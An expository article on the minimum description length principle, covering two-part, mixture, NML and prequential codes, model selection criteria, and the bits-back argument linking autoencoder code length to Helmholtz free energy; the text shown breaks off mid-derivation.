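# Minimum description length, Helmholtz free energy and generalisation in machine learning

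## Why should the shortest description of the data come from the best model?

Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, the best model of a set of data is the one that lets a person write down the data, together with whatever a reader needs to know about the model, in the fewest bits. The information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed the principle in 1978, and statisticians have since used it for problems such as deciding how many parameters a model should have. In 1993 Geoffrey Hinton and Richard Zemel brought it into neural network research. They studied autoencoders, which are networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it, and showed that the description length an autoencoder should minimise has the mathematical form of Helmholtz free energy, a quantity from thermodynamics. Much of modern generative modelling derives from that objective.

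Brevity is connected to being right because data can be compressed only by using a pattern in them, and anyone who has found the pattern can also use it to predict what comes next. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) compares three strings of 10,000 bits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, and a one-line program prints it. The second records the tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the string itself will print it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s in no evident order, and a suitable code shortens it to roughly 7,200 bits.

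### Overfitting

A model that fits past data well may still predict badly. For any n points with different x-values, some polynomial of degree n − 1 or less passes exactly through all of them. If fit were the only criterion, we would always choose this polynomial, even when the points scatter around a gentle curve because of measurement error. The polynomial would then fit the errors as well as the curve, which statisticians call overfitting. It may swing wildly between the points, and it typically fits a second sample from the same source very badly. A straight line fitted to the same points can fail in the opposite way, by missing the curve.

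Every practical method of model selection therefore trades fit against complexity. The difficulty is deciding how much the fit must improve to justify one more coefficient. MDL measures both fit and complexity in bits, which requires a precise way to calculate how many bits a description takes.

### Codes and probabilities

A code gives each possible outcome its own string of binary digits, called a codeword. MDL uses prefix codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so a receiver can split a message into codewords without separators. For example, if the codewords are 0 for a, 10 for b and 11 for c, the receiver can only read 0001110 as aaacb.

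Short codewords are scarce, and the Kraft inequality, which Leon Kraft published in 1949, puts a number on the scarcity. Consider all infinitely long binary strings. A codeword of length L takes up the strings that begin with it, which make up a fraction 2^(−L) of the total. In a prefix code no string can begin with two different codewords, so these fractions do not overlap and cannot add up to more than 1:

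sum over all outcomes x of 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1

Conversely, a prefix code exists for any list of whole-number lengths that satisfies the inequality. One can build it by assigning the fractions in order, starting with the shortest codeword.

Probabilities obey the same limit, since they too are non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Setting 2^(−L) equal to p gives L = −log2 p, so an outcome of probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, one of probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one of probability 1/1000 takes about 10. Real codewords have whole-number lengths, so these values must be rounded up, but a sender who encodes a long sequence as a single outcome loses less than one bit in all, and MDL ignores the rounding. Any prefix code also defines probabilities 2^(−L(x)), though they may add up to less than 1. Choosing a code is therefore equivalent to choosing a probability distribution. This choice does not commit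 anyone to a belief about where the data came from, as Hansen and Yu insist in *Model Selection and the Principle of Minimum Description Length*, because a distribution can serve as a good code for data that it did not produce.

A short description is also informative because short codewords are scarce. There are 2^n binary strings of length n, but fewer than 2^(n−k) descriptions shorter than n − k bits, so any code can shorten at most a fraction 2^(−k) of the strings by more than k bits. If the data are tosses of a fair coin, the chance of saving more than 20 bits is below one in a million. This holds only if the sender and receiver fixed the code before seeing the data, because afterwards anyone can design a code in which the single digit 1 stands for the string that turned up. When the code is fixed in advance, a large saving means that either the data contain a pattern the code exploits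 or something very improbable has happened.

### Entropy, KL divergence and training loss

Suppose now that the data do come from some distribution P. A code with lengths −log2 P(x) has the expected length

H(P) = −sum of P(x) log2 P(x)

which is the entropy of P. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in 1948 that no prefix code does better on average. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, and a coin that lands heads 70% of the time has an entropy of about 0.881 bits.

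In practice nobody knows P, and the sender uses a code for some other distribution Q. The expected length is then −sum of P(x) log2 Q(x), the cross-entropy. The difference between it and the entropy is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, the expected number of extra bits paid for using the wrong code:

D(P‖Q) = sum of P(x) log2 (P(x)/Q(x))

The divergence is never negative. Since ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, the sum of P(x) ln(Q(x)/P(x)) is at most the sum of Q(x) − P(x), which is at most zero; flipping the sign gives the result. The divergence is zero only when Q = P. Encoding the 70% coin with a fair-coin code takes 1 bit per toss, when 0.881 would be enough, so the divergence is about 0.119 bits per toss. The divergence is an average, but for independent data the law of large numbers implies that the code with the smaller divergence will almost certainly give the shorter message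 for an actual sample, once the sample is long enough. The difference in length grows in proportion to the sample size.

Most neural network classifiers and language models train by minimising cross-entropy loss, which is a code length. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Added up over the training text, the loss is the number of bits a sender would need to transmit that text to a receiver who already has the model. (Software usually takes natural logarithms; dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts to bits.) For an image classifier, the same sum is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who has the images and the classifier.

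But this assumes the receiver already has the model, so the message length doesn't include the model's description. Like the polynomial through every point, a network that had memorised its training text could bring the loss and the message length close to zero without having learned any pattern that extends to new text.

### The two-part code

The remedy is to charge for the model. In a two-part code the sender first transmits a model and then the data encoded with its help, and MDL in its earliest form selects the model that minimises

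L(model) + L(data given model)

A model here means one fully specified distribution, including its parameter values. The first term is the length of the model's codeword in a code agreed beforehand. This length depends on the code chosen, which causes much of the later difficulty. The second term is −log2 of the probability that the model assigns to the data, so it shrinks as the fit improves.

Suppose a sender has to transmit a table of heights from which someone dropped an object and the times it took to fall. The sender can list both columns in full, or give the coefficients of a quadratic law, the heights, and the small deviations of the measured times from the law. The coefficients take some bits but save many more. A polynomial of very high degree would shrink the deviations further, perhaps to zero, but the message would also have to include each extra coefficient. Grünwald gives an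 extreme example using Markov chains, which are models in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of preceding ones. For any sequence of n bits, there is a chain of order n − 1 that assigns the sequence probability 1, so the data take no further bits once the chain is specified. But to specify the chain, the sender has to spell out its starting state, which is the first n − 1 bits of the data, so those bits have only moved from the description of the data to the description of the model.

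Suppose we want to send the results of 1,000 coin tosses. A code designed for a fair coin uses 1 bit per toss, so the message takes 1,000 bits whatever the outcome. Alternatively, we can send the number of heads first and then encode the tosses with a code designed for a coin of that bias. The number of heads can take 1,001 values, from 0 to 1,000, so sending it takes log2(1001), or about 10 bits.

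Suppose there are 700 heads. Each head now costs −log2 0.7, about 0.515 bits, and each tail costs −log2 0.3, about 1.737 bits. The tosses come to about 881 bits and the whole message to about 891, so the biased model wins by a wide margin. With 520 heads the tosses cost about 999 bits and the total is about 1,009. The fair coin wins, even though the biased coin fits the data better. A coin whose bias matches the observed proportion never fits worse than a fair one; here the improvement is worth about 1 bit and the price is 10. (The receiver also needs to know which of the two codes is in use. That takes one bit either way and does not affect the comparison.)

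The saving on the tosses is the KL divergence between the observed proportion and the fair coin, times 1,000, which is about 119 bits in the first case and a little over 1 in the second. The biased coin starts to give the shorter description at 559 heads. For a fair coin the standard deviation of the count is about 16, so 559 is nearly four standard deviations above the expected 500, which makes this a rather demanding test. A sender who stated the proportion only roughly would need fewer bits for it and would switch to the biased coin at a lower count of heads. Universal codes, which serve a whole family of models at once, make this kind of saving systematically.

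Real data behave in the same way. Hansen and Yu took 6,429 daily up-or-down marks from the Dow Jones index between 1962 and 1988. One series recorded whether each day's return was higher than the previous day's, and 49.49% of its marks were ups. The two-part code needed 6,441 bits for this series, 12 more than a plain listing. A second series recorded the same for volatility. It had 31.47% ups, and the code shortened it to 5,789 bits. Part of what the biased coin treated as noise in the return series was a dependence between successive days. When Hansen and Yu let each day's probability depend on the previous day's mark, estimating the probabilities as they went along, the return series fell to 6,181 bits.

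### Shortest programs

A richer class of models can uncover patterns that a poorer one misses, so the natural limit is a class that allows every pattern a computer can produce. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at this idea independently in the 1960s. Solomonoff wanted a theory of prediction. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), he gave sequences prior probabilities according to the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine (an idealised general-purpose computer) print them. Kolmogorov wanted a measure of the information in an individual object, whereas Shannon's entropy describes a random source. He thought entropy suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams but could not see how to apply it to a novel (quoted in Grünwald and Vitányi, *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, 2008).

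The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it and halts. The first n binary digits of π look random, yet their complexity grows only like log n, because a fixed program can compute them given n.

The complexity of a string, meaning the length of its shortest program, depends on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two general-purpose languages, there is a constant C such that the complexities of every string in the two languages differ by at most C. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) proves this by taking the shortest Java program for a string and putting in front of it a compiler, written in LISP, that translates Java into LISP. The result is a LISP program for the same string, longer by the length of the compiler, which doesn't depend on the string. The same argument works in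 the other direction. The constant hardly matters for very long strings, but for a small sample it can exceed the rest of the description length.

A worse problem is that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The second program would consist of the first program, a loop and the number one million, so it may well be far shorter than a million bits, yet it would print a string that no program that short can print. If the first program is too long for this, replacing one million with a large enough N still gives a contradiction, because writing down N takes only about log2 N bits. A search can still find shorter programs for a string, but in general there is no way to tell when it has found the shortest.

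### From message length to MDL

In *An information measure for classification*, Wallace and Boulton (1968) gave a computable version of the idea without knowing of Kolmogorov's work. They wanted an objective test of the best way to sort objects into classes, such as specimens into species, and proposed choosing the classification that allows "the briefest recording of all the attribute information". Their message describes the classes, names each object's class, then encodes the object's measurements using the distribution for that class. They recognised that the description of the classes must count towards the message length, because the receiver does not know it beforehand. If it were left out, adding classes would only shorten the message, and the data could never determine how many classes there are. Wallace and his co-workers developed the method under the name minimum message length.

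Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, chose the model that minimises the number of digits needed to write down an observed time series. This criterion determined both the model's structure, such as its number of parameters, and the values of those parameters. According to Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, this paper coined the term MDL. Accounts of Rissanen's influences differ slightly. Roos, in *Minimum Description Length Principle*, names Solomonoff as the inspiration, while Grünwald's more detailed history says that Rissanen was unaware of Solomonoff at the time and drew on Kolmogorov and the statistician Hirotugu Akaike.

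Rissanen restricted the descriptions allowed in Kolmogorov's scheme. Instead of all programs, MDL admits only codes that correspond to probability distributions in a chosen class. The lengths of these codes can be calculated, but the codes miss some patterns. For example, a coin model cannot compress the binary digits of π, even though a short program can generate them. When the data are independent tosses of a biased coin, however, the restriction adds almost nothing to the description length. Grünwald and Vitányi note that the shortest program for n such tosses also needs about n times the entropy of the coin.

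The relation to Bayesian inference is closer and more disputed. A Bayesian multiplies each model's prior probability by the probability that the model gives to the data, then normalises to get the posterior. The −log2 of that product is the length of the two-part code, with L(model) equal to −log2 of the prior. Wallace and Boulton pointed out that the shortest message therefore picks the model with the highest posterior probability. Minimum message length has stayed Bayesian, whereas Rissanen treats L(model) only as the length of a codeword, which expresses no degree of belief that the model is true.

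A model's code length is well defined even when everyone knows the model is false, whereas it is hard to say what a prior probability for its truth would mean. Spam filters, for example, have worked well with a model that treats the words of an email as independent of one another, which they are not. In the foreword to Grünwald's *The Minimum Description Length Principle* (2007), Rissanen wrote that the aim is to find a good explanation of the data, not a "true" mechanism behind them, and conceded that many find this view unpalatable. Grünwald describes his own position as somewhat milder. He keeps the idealised case, in which one of the models did generate the data, as a sanity check. A sound method should eventually find that model, and two-part MDL with a fixed code for the models does so for a wide range of model classes.

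Preferring short descriptions also does not require assuming that the world is simple. Suppose the true curve is the exponential function, which no polynomial equals, and the only available models are polynomials. On a small noisy sample, MDL selects a low degree because describing more coefficients would take more bits than they would save in describing the data. As the sample grows, the selected degree rises, and with high probability the fitted polynomials converge to the exponential curve over the whole interval from which the data come.

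## How is a description length computed for a model with adjustable parameters?

The bias of a coin can be any number between 0 and 1, and most of these numbers have infinitely many digits. A sender must therefore round the bias to transmit it, and the description length depends on the rounding. The earlier two-part code for 1,000 tosses used about 10 bits to send the exact number of heads, which fixes the bias to the nearest thousandth. Suppose the sender and receiver instead agree on a list of 19 biases, from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Naming one takes only 4.2 bits. If 700 tosses land heads, the best value, 0.70, is on the list. If they had agreed on 20 biases from 0.025 to 0.975, again in steps of 0.05, naming one would take 4.3 bits, and using 0.675 in place of 0.70 would add 2.1 bits to the description of the tosses. The full description is therefore 10, 4.2 or 6.4 bits longer than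 the description of the tosses with a bias of 0.70, depending on a rounding scheme chosen independently of the coin.

Halving the spacing between the listed parameter values adds one bit per parameter. A rounding error of size e lengthens the description of n data points by an amount proportional to n times e², so a spacing much finer than 1/√n gains little. Grünwald notes that a spacing of 1/√n gives shorter descriptions than a spacing of 1/n. It roughly halves the number of bits per parameter, from log2 n to ½ log2 n. But the even spacing in the example is a poor choice near the ends of the range. If all 1,000 tosses land tails, describing them takes 74 bits using a coin with bias 0.05 and none using a coin that always lands tails.

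*Entropic Strict Minimum Message Length and Its Connections to PAC-Bayes and NML* (2026) explains that the strict form of minimum message length chooses the list of parameter values that makes the message shortest on average under a prior. MDL is mostly designed to limit the worst case instead, and its later versions don't use a list.

### Regret

A sender cannot encode every data set with the member of the family that fits it best without saying which member that is. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) points out that the Kraft inequality applies to single distributions, so a family does not determine a code. For example, with two coin tosses, the coin that best fits each sequence gives it probability 1 for two heads, 1 for two tails, and 1/4 for each of the mixed sequences. These numbers add up to 2.5, but the probabilities behind a code can add up to at most 1.

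A universal code is a single code that comes close to this ideal for every data set. Its regret is the number of bits by which it falls short:

regret(Q, x) = −log2 Q(x) − [−log2 p(x | θ̂(x))]

Here x is the whole data set, Q is the distribution corresponding to the code, and θ̂(x) is the maximum likelihood estimate, the parameter value that gives x the highest probability. A code is universal if its regret grows more slowly than the number of data points, so that the regret per point shrinks to zero. Two-part codes can meet this condition. For example, if a family contains M distributions, a sender can identify the best one with log2 M bits, regardless of the amount of data.

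### The Bayesian mixture code

We can also turn a family into a single distribution by averaging its members with a prior w:

Q(x) = ∫ p(x | θ) w(θ) dθ

If the family is finite or countable, the integral is a sum of non-negative terms, so it is at least as large as any one of them. The mixture code is therefore never longer than the two-part code with the same prior, and it is shorter whenever more than one member gives the data a positive probability. The two-part code wastes codewords because it reserves a separate one for the same data under each parameter value, and the sender uses only the shortest.

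For a coin with a uniform prior, the integral can be worked out exactly. If h of n tosses land heads, the code length is

log2(n + 1) + log2(number of sequences of length n with h heads)

The mixture code is equivalent to stating the number of heads, which takes 10 bits as before, and then identifying which sequence with that many heads occurred. The two-part code also states the number of heads, but still reserves codewords for sequences with a different number. With 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the mixture code needs about 886 bits, a regret of 4.8 bits compared with 10 for the two-part code. The mixture code's regret varies with the data, from 4.7 bits when half the tosses are heads to 10 bits when all of them land the same way.

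### Normalised maximum likelihood

In 1987 Yuri Shtarkov found the code whose largest regret is as small as possible. Start with the impossible ideal, which gives each data set the probability it has under its own best-fitting parameters. Add these up over all data sets y that could have occurred:

C = sum over y of p(y | θ̂(y))

Dividing by C produces a proper distribution, called normalised maximum likelihood or NML:

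Q(x) = p(x | θ̂(x)) / C

NML's regret is log2 C for every data set, because it differs from the ideal only in the division by C. Any other distribution must give at least one data set a lower probability than NML does, because its probabilities also add up to at most 1. Its regret on that data set exceeds log2 C, so its worst-case regret is higher than NML's.

For two tosses, C is 2.5. NML gives probability 0.4 to each sequence with two identical tosses and 0.1 to each mixed one, so the regret is 1.3 bits for every sequence. For 1,000 tosses, C is about 40.3, so the penalty for a free bias is 5.3 bits whatever the number of heads, compared with 10 bits for sending the count. The description of 700 heads shrinks from 891 bits to just under 887. The biased coin now gives a shorter description than the fair one from 543 heads upwards, instead of from 559.

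C can be read as the number of distributions that can be distinguished using the data. For a family of M distributions, Grünwald shows that C equals M minus a sum of error probabilities, one for each member. A member's error probability is the probability that data drawn from it fit another member better. With enough independent data, these probabilities approach zero and C approaches M. The coin family is infinite, but only about 40 biases can be distinguished in this loose sense with 1,000 tosses, and about 80 with 4,000.

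NML has two practical drawbacks. First, the sender must know the length of the data in advance. Grünwald and Roos compute that a sequence of coin tosses starts with two tails with probability 0.4 under the NML code for two tosses, but 0.397 under the code for three, so these codes do not extend one another. Second, the sum C includes a term for every possible data set. For a coin one can group the sequences by their number of heads, but for a neural network one would have to find the best-fitting weights for every possible training set. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) calls this intractable and uses a prequential code instead.

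### The prequential code

Rissanen and the statistician Philip Dawid independently developed this approach in 1984. A prequential code encodes each item with a model fitted only to the items before it:

Q(x1, …, xn) = p(x1 | θ0) × p(x2 | θ1) × … × p(xn | θn−1)

Here θi is the estimate from the first i items, and θ0 is a starting value agreed beforehand. When the receiver decodes item i + 1, they already have the first i items and can compute θi by the same procedure as the sender, so the sender never transmits a parameter. The code length is the sum of the losses from predicting each item before it is used to fit the model. A model family that overfits predicts these items badly and so gets a long code.

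If each toss is coded using the proportion of heads observed so far, two initial tails give heads a probability of 0, and a head on the third toss would take infinitely many bits. Laplace's rule avoids this by estimating the probability of heads after m tosses, h of them heads, as (h + 1)/(m + 2), as if one extra head and one extra tail had occurred. The resulting code is identical to the Bayesian mixture with a uniform prior. Adding half a head and half a tail instead gives a lower worst-case regret. A bound in *Coding on countably infinite alphabets* (2008) implies that this regret is at most about 5.8 bits for 1,000 tosses. For most proportions of heads, the regret is close to the 5.3 bits of NML.

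Prequential and mixture codes match exactly for coins and dice, but only approximately for most other families. The guarantees for prequential codes are also weaker. Grünwald and Roos report that the regret of a prequential code has the usual size on average if the data come from a member of the family. Otherwise, for a family with one parameter, the leading term is multiplied by the ratio of the data's variance to the variance under the best member.

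### The cost of a parameter

For large samples all these codes have nearly the same regret, and the Bayesian mixture gives the easiest derivation. As θ moves away from its best value, the probability of the data falls off approximately as a bell curve:

p(x | θ) ≈ p(x | θ̂) exp(−n I(θ̂)(θ − θ̂)²/2)

The quantity I(θ) is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the fit to a typical data point worsens as the parameter moves. The area under the curve is its height times √(2π/(nI)). Multiplying by the prior density at θ̂ and taking −log2 gives

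regret ≈ ½ log2(n/2π) + log2 √I(θ̂) − log2 w(θ̂)

With k parameters, ½ becomes k/2 and I becomes the determinant |I| of a k-by-k matrix. The last two terms depend on where the best fit lies, but they add up to a constant if the prior is proportional to √|I|. This choice is the Jeffreys prior, and for a coin it corresponds to adding half a head and half a tail. The regret is then

(k/2) log2(n/2π) + log2 ∫ √|I(θ)| dθ

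The NML penalty log2 C has the same expansion. According to *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures* (2024), this expansion is also a lower limit on the worst-case penalty of any code for large samples, under fairly general conditions.

Prequential coding explains the logarithm in another way. A model with k parameters fitted to i items uses on average about k/(2i) nats more than the best model to encode the next item, where a nat is 1.44 bits. Adding up these extra nats for i from 1 to n gives roughly (k/2) ln n nats. Most of this total comes from the early predictions, when there is little data to estimate the parameters from.

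For the coin, I(θ) is 1/(θ(1 − θ)) and the integral is π. With n = 1,000, the two terms are 3.7 and 1.7 bits, and their sum before rounding is 5.3, which agrees with the direct calculation of C. (Grünwald's tutorial mistakenly gives I(θ) as θ(1 − θ), which would make the penalty about 2.3 bits.) For 1,000 throws of a six-sided die, which has five free parameters, the same calculation gives about 22 bits. This uses the general formula for the integral in *Sequential Universal Modeling for Non-Binary Sequences with Constrained Distributions* (2020).

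The integral is a geometric term that measures the volume of the family in units of distinguishability. Its value is the same whether we describe a coin by its probability of heads or by its odds. It can also differ between families with the same number of parameters. Grünwald describes two laws from psychophysics that relate the physical intensity of a stimulus to how strong it seems. Fechner's law is y = a ln(x + b) and Stevens's is y = ax^b, each with added noise. In one experiment, researchers generated many samples of four points from Fechner's law and fitted both laws to each sample. Stevens's law still fitted better in 67% of cases. A penalty that only counts parameters would be the same for both laws, but the geometric term is larger for Stevens's law because it is more flexible.

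The expansion requires the number of parameters to be fixed and much smaller than the number of data points. It also requires a finite integral and a single well-behaved optimum that stays away from the edge of the parameter range. Models of coins, dice and Markov chains, along with many standard families, satisfy these conditions if the parameter range is suitable, but mixtures of several distributions generally don't. Large neural networks violate them badly, and a different coefficient then replaces k/2.

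### AIC, BIC and cross-validation

Statisticians often use simpler criteria that add a fixed penalty per parameter to the code length of the data under the best fit. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz proposed in 1978, adds ½ log2 n bits per parameter, the part of the MDL penalty that grows with sample size. Akaike's criterion (AIC) adds 1 nat, or 1.44 bits, per parameter for any sample size. The table shows the results of applying them to 1,000 tosses. The last column gives the probability that a fair coin produces enough heads or enough tails to be classified as biased under each criterion.

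| Criterion | Penalty for a free bias | Heads needed to prefer it | Chance of rejecting a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 1.4 bits | 523 | 15% |
| BIC | 5.0 bits | 542 | 0.9% |
| NML | 5.3 bits | 543 | 0.7% |
| Two-part code with exact count | 10.0 bits | 559 | 0.02% |

As the number of tosses grows, the chance of wrongly rejecting a fair coin falls towards zero under BIC and MDL, but stays near 16% under AIC. BIC and MDL are consistent, which means that if any of a finite number of families contains the true distribution, they eventually settle on the smallest one that does. AIC may keep choosing a family that is too large.

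AIC, by contrast, is designed to predict the next observation well. Suppose that the coin has a true bias of 0.52. Compared with using the true bias, treating the coin as fair adds about 0.00115 bits per future toss. Using a bias estimated from n tosses adds about 0.72/n bits on average, so the estimate becomes the better predictor after about 600 tosses. AIC typically switches to the biased coin at about that point. NML typically keeps the fair coin until about 5,000 tosses, so between those points it typically selects the worse predictor.

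Cross-validation usually leads to the same choice of model as AIC. In the leave-one-out form, the statistician removes each item in turn, fits the model to the other n − 1 and scores its prediction of the missing item. A prequential code also scores predictions of unseen items, but it includes the poor ones made at the start, which are weak evidence of how well a family predicts once it has been fitted to all the data.

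Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, traced the slow predictions of Bayesian and MDL methods to this early loss. They encoded Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray* character by character with two Markov chain families, one predicting each character from the previous character and the other from the previous two. The simpler family predicted better for about the first 100,000 characters and built up a lead of some 40,000 bits. The richer family predicted better from then on, but did not make up the deficit until about character 310,000. Throughout that period, a Bayesian average of the two families kept following the simpler one.

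Their remedy, the switch distribution, is a mixture over the moments at which one could change from one family to the other. In the simplest case, with a single switch from Q0 to Q1,

Q(x) = sum over i of π(i) × Q0(x1, …, xi−1) × Q1(xi, …, xn | x1, …, xi−1)

The weight π(i) can be 1/(i(i + 1)), in which case a switch at character 100,000 adds about 33 bits to the description length, far fewer than the 40,000 bits at stake. On Wilde's novel, the switch distribution began to follow the richer family almost as soon as that family became the better predictor.

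Model selection with the switch distribution is consistent. Van Erven and colleagues presented it as resolving the conflict between AIC and BIC, though Grünwald and Roos later wrote that it almost resolves the conflict. With a finite number of families, its predictions can fall short of the best rate by a factor of order log log n, which grows extremely slowly. Yuhong Yang proved in 2005 that every consistent method must predict slightly worse than the optimum in some situations, so some shortfall is unavoidable.

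### Families with an infinite penalty

The NML penalty is infinite for many common families. One example is the family of normal distributions with a known standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean. If the sample mean must lie between a and b, then C is (b − a)√(n/2π), which grows without limit as the interval widens. Restricting the sample mean to a fixed interval makes the penalty finite, but the choice of end points is as arbitrary as the choice of precision in a two-part code.

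Grünwald and Roos handle such families with a luckiness function v, which gives every parameter value a non-negative weight:

Q(x) = max over θ of [p(x | θ) v(θ)] / C_v

C_v is the sum, or for continuous data the integral, of the numerator over all possible data sets. Any v that makes C_v finite can be used. If parameters with large v fit the data well, the statistician is lucky and gets a short code. For the unknown mean, we can use v(μ) = exp(−μ²/2). With 100 observations, the regret is then 3.3 bits if the sample mean is 0 and 9.8 bits if it is 3. If v is constant, the method is the same as ordinary NML.

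A luckiness function resembles a prior, but it need not integrate to 1 or express a belief. For example, a statistician may favour regressions with few variables because they would be useful if they worked, while feeling sure that a larger regression will predict better once there are more data. The Lasso, a regression method that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients, uses a luckiness function that falls exponentially with that size.

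The result still depends on the choice of luckiness function v, so some arbitrariness remains. Grünwald and Roos recommend a constant v whenever it gives a finite penalty. Otherwise, they suggest setting aside the first few observations and using the probability of those observations under θ as v(θ). *Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models* (2020) instead uses an optimality criterion to select v from a set of candidates.

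Later work has mostly tried to make these penalties computable. Suzuki and Yamanishi (2018), in *Exact Calculation of Normalized Maximum Likelihood Code Length Using Fourier Analysis*, derived exact penalties for many standard families, adding a luckiness function where the integral diverges. Lau and Choi (2026), in *The Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Regular Non-Smooth Models*, extended exact calculation to estimators with kinks, such as the Lasso. In their experiments, settings chosen by the NML criterion predicted about as well as those chosen by cross-validation, without holding out any data, though the amount of computation grows with the cube of the problem's size. Their theory doesn't cover neural networks with more parameters than the data can determine, because many changes to those parameters don't affect the fit.

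## Why does the code length of an autoencoder equal a Helmholtz free energy?

A two-part code wastes bits by reserving several codewords for the same data. Neural networks that compress data can waste bits in the same way, because several internal descriptions of one image may be almost equally good. Hinton and Zemel, in *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy* (1993), showed how a sender can recover these bits. The remaining description length is an average energy minus an entropy, which is the formula for Helmholtz free energy.

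### Three costs

In an autoencoder, an encoder converts an input, such as an image, into a pattern of activity in a layer of hidden units, and a decoder converts that pattern into an approximate copy of the input. The encoder's adjustable numbers are called recognition weights, and the decoder's are called generative weights. Researchers call the hidden pattern the code for that input, whereas in information theory a code is a whole system of codewords.

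An autoencoder trained only to copy its input may not compress it. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives the example of an encoder and a decoder that both output their input unchanged. The copy is perfect, but the code is as long as the input. The training objective therefore has to include the code length.

Hinton and Zemel imagined a sender who must transmit a set of inputs exactly. For each input, the sender transmits the code and then the residuals, which are the differences between the input and the decoder's reconstruction. The receiver runs the decoder on the code and adds the residuals. The total description length is the number of bits needed to send the codes, the residuals and the generative weights, which the receiver needs only once to run the decoder. Hinton and Zemel used this thought experiment to derive a quantity that training should minimise.

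If the sender and receiver have agreed on a prior probability π_i for each code i, naming that code takes −log2 π_i bits. For the residuals, they agree on a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and round each residual to a multiple of a small width t. The probability of a residual r is then about t times the height of the curve at r, so sending it takes

−log2 t + ½ log2(2πσ²) + r²/(2σ² ln 2) bits

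Only the last term depends on the residual. With σ fixed, minimising the reconstruction cost therefore means minimising the squared error.

Two older methods are special cases of this scheme. If the network has a few linear hidden units and the bits needed to send the code are not counted, it performs principal components analysis, which describes data by the few directions in which they vary most. If exactly one of m hidden units is active at a time, the network is a vector quantiser. Each unit stores a typical input, and the code identifies the closest one, which takes at most log2 m bits on average. Hinton and Zemel (1996), in *Minimizing Description Length in an Unsupervised Neural Network*, a longer account of the same work, point out that principal components analysis is limited to linear mappings and that a vector quantiser needs at least 2^N hidden units for its codes to carry N bits.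 They wanted a non-linear method whose codes combine many units.

### The bits-back argument

The energy E_i of code i is the number of bits needed to send the input using that code, if the receiver already has the decoder. It is the sum of the bits that specify the code and the bits that specify the reconstruction error.

Suppose that two codes for the same image both have an energy of 10 bits, so that sending either code takes 10 bits. The receiver will reconstruct the same image either way, so the sender can use the choice of code to convey part of an unrelated file. Suppose this file is already compressed as far as possible, so that its bits look like the tosses of a fair coin. The procedure is as follows.

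1. The sender runs the encoder on the image and finds the two codes.
2. The sender reads the next bit of the file and picks the first code if it is 0 and the second if it is 1.
3. The sender transmits that code and its residuals, which takes 10 bits.
4. The receiver runs the decoder, adds the residuals and obtains the exact image.
5. The receiver runs the encoder on the image, finds the same two codes, and infers the bit of the file from the code that arrived.

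The 10 bits convey both the image and one bit of the file. The sender would have had to transmit that bit anyway, so the description length of the image is 9 bits.

The last step requires the recognition weights, which the sender never transmitted. The receiver can obtain them by reconstructing the whole training set and then running the same learning algorithm as the sender. The encoder therefore adds nothing to the description length, however complicated it is. Hinton and Zemel note that only the generative weights need to be simple when the description length includes the bits needed to describe the model.

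The idea is older than the autoencoder paper. According to Honkela and Valpola's *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (2004), Chris Wallace, the co-inventor of minimum message length, presented such a scheme in 1990. Hinton and Drew van Camp named it "bits-back" in 1993, when they applied it to a network's weights.

The saving depends on having other bits to send. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) points out that without them, random choice gives a longer expected message than the best two-part code. A practical compressor can use earlier compressed images as a source of random-looking bits, but it needs some extra bits to start. *Proteus* (2026) notes that these extra bits can be spread over a long series of images but not over a single image. The difficulty hardly matters for MDL, because the aim is to calculate a length, not transmit a message.

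### From two codes to many

In general the sender picks code i with some probability q_i, which may depend on the input. The expected number of bits sent is the sum of q_i E_i. To pick codes with unequal probabilities, the sender treats the file as a message in a prefix code designed for those probabilities. With probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, for example, the sender picks the first code on reading 0, the second on reading 10 and the third on reading 11. Picking code i uses up −log2 q_i bits of the file, and the receiver gets them back. (If these values are not whole numbers, the same method works over a long series of choices.) The expected number of recovered bits is the entropy H(q), so the description length of the input is

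F = sum of q_i E_i − H(q)

This is the free energy, and its two terms favour different choices of code. Always using the lowest-energy code minimises the first term but recovers no bits, while choosing among all codes with equal probability recovers the most bits but often uses long codes.

To find the best compromise, define

Z = sum over i of 2^(−E_i)

b_i = 2^(−E_i) / Z

The numbers b_i add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution, which physicists call the Boltzmann distribution. Z is the partition function. Taking logarithms gives E_i = −log2 b_i − log2 Z, and substituting this into F gives

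F = sum of q_i log2(q_i/b_i) − log2 Z = D(q‖b) − log2 Z

The KL divergence D(q‖b) is zero when q = b and positive otherwise, so the Boltzmann distribution b minimises F. The minimum is −log2 Z, and choosing codes from any other distribution q makes F exactly D(q‖b) bits larger.

We can also express Z in terms of probabilities. Since E_i is a code length, 2^(−E_i) is the prior probability of code i times the probability that the decoder and the residual curve then give to the input x. This product is the joint probability of the code and the input. Adding it up over all codes gives p(x), the total probability of the input under the model, so Z = p(x). Dividing the joint probability by p(x) is Bayes' rule, so the Boltzmann distribution is the posterior distribution over codes. The free energy is then

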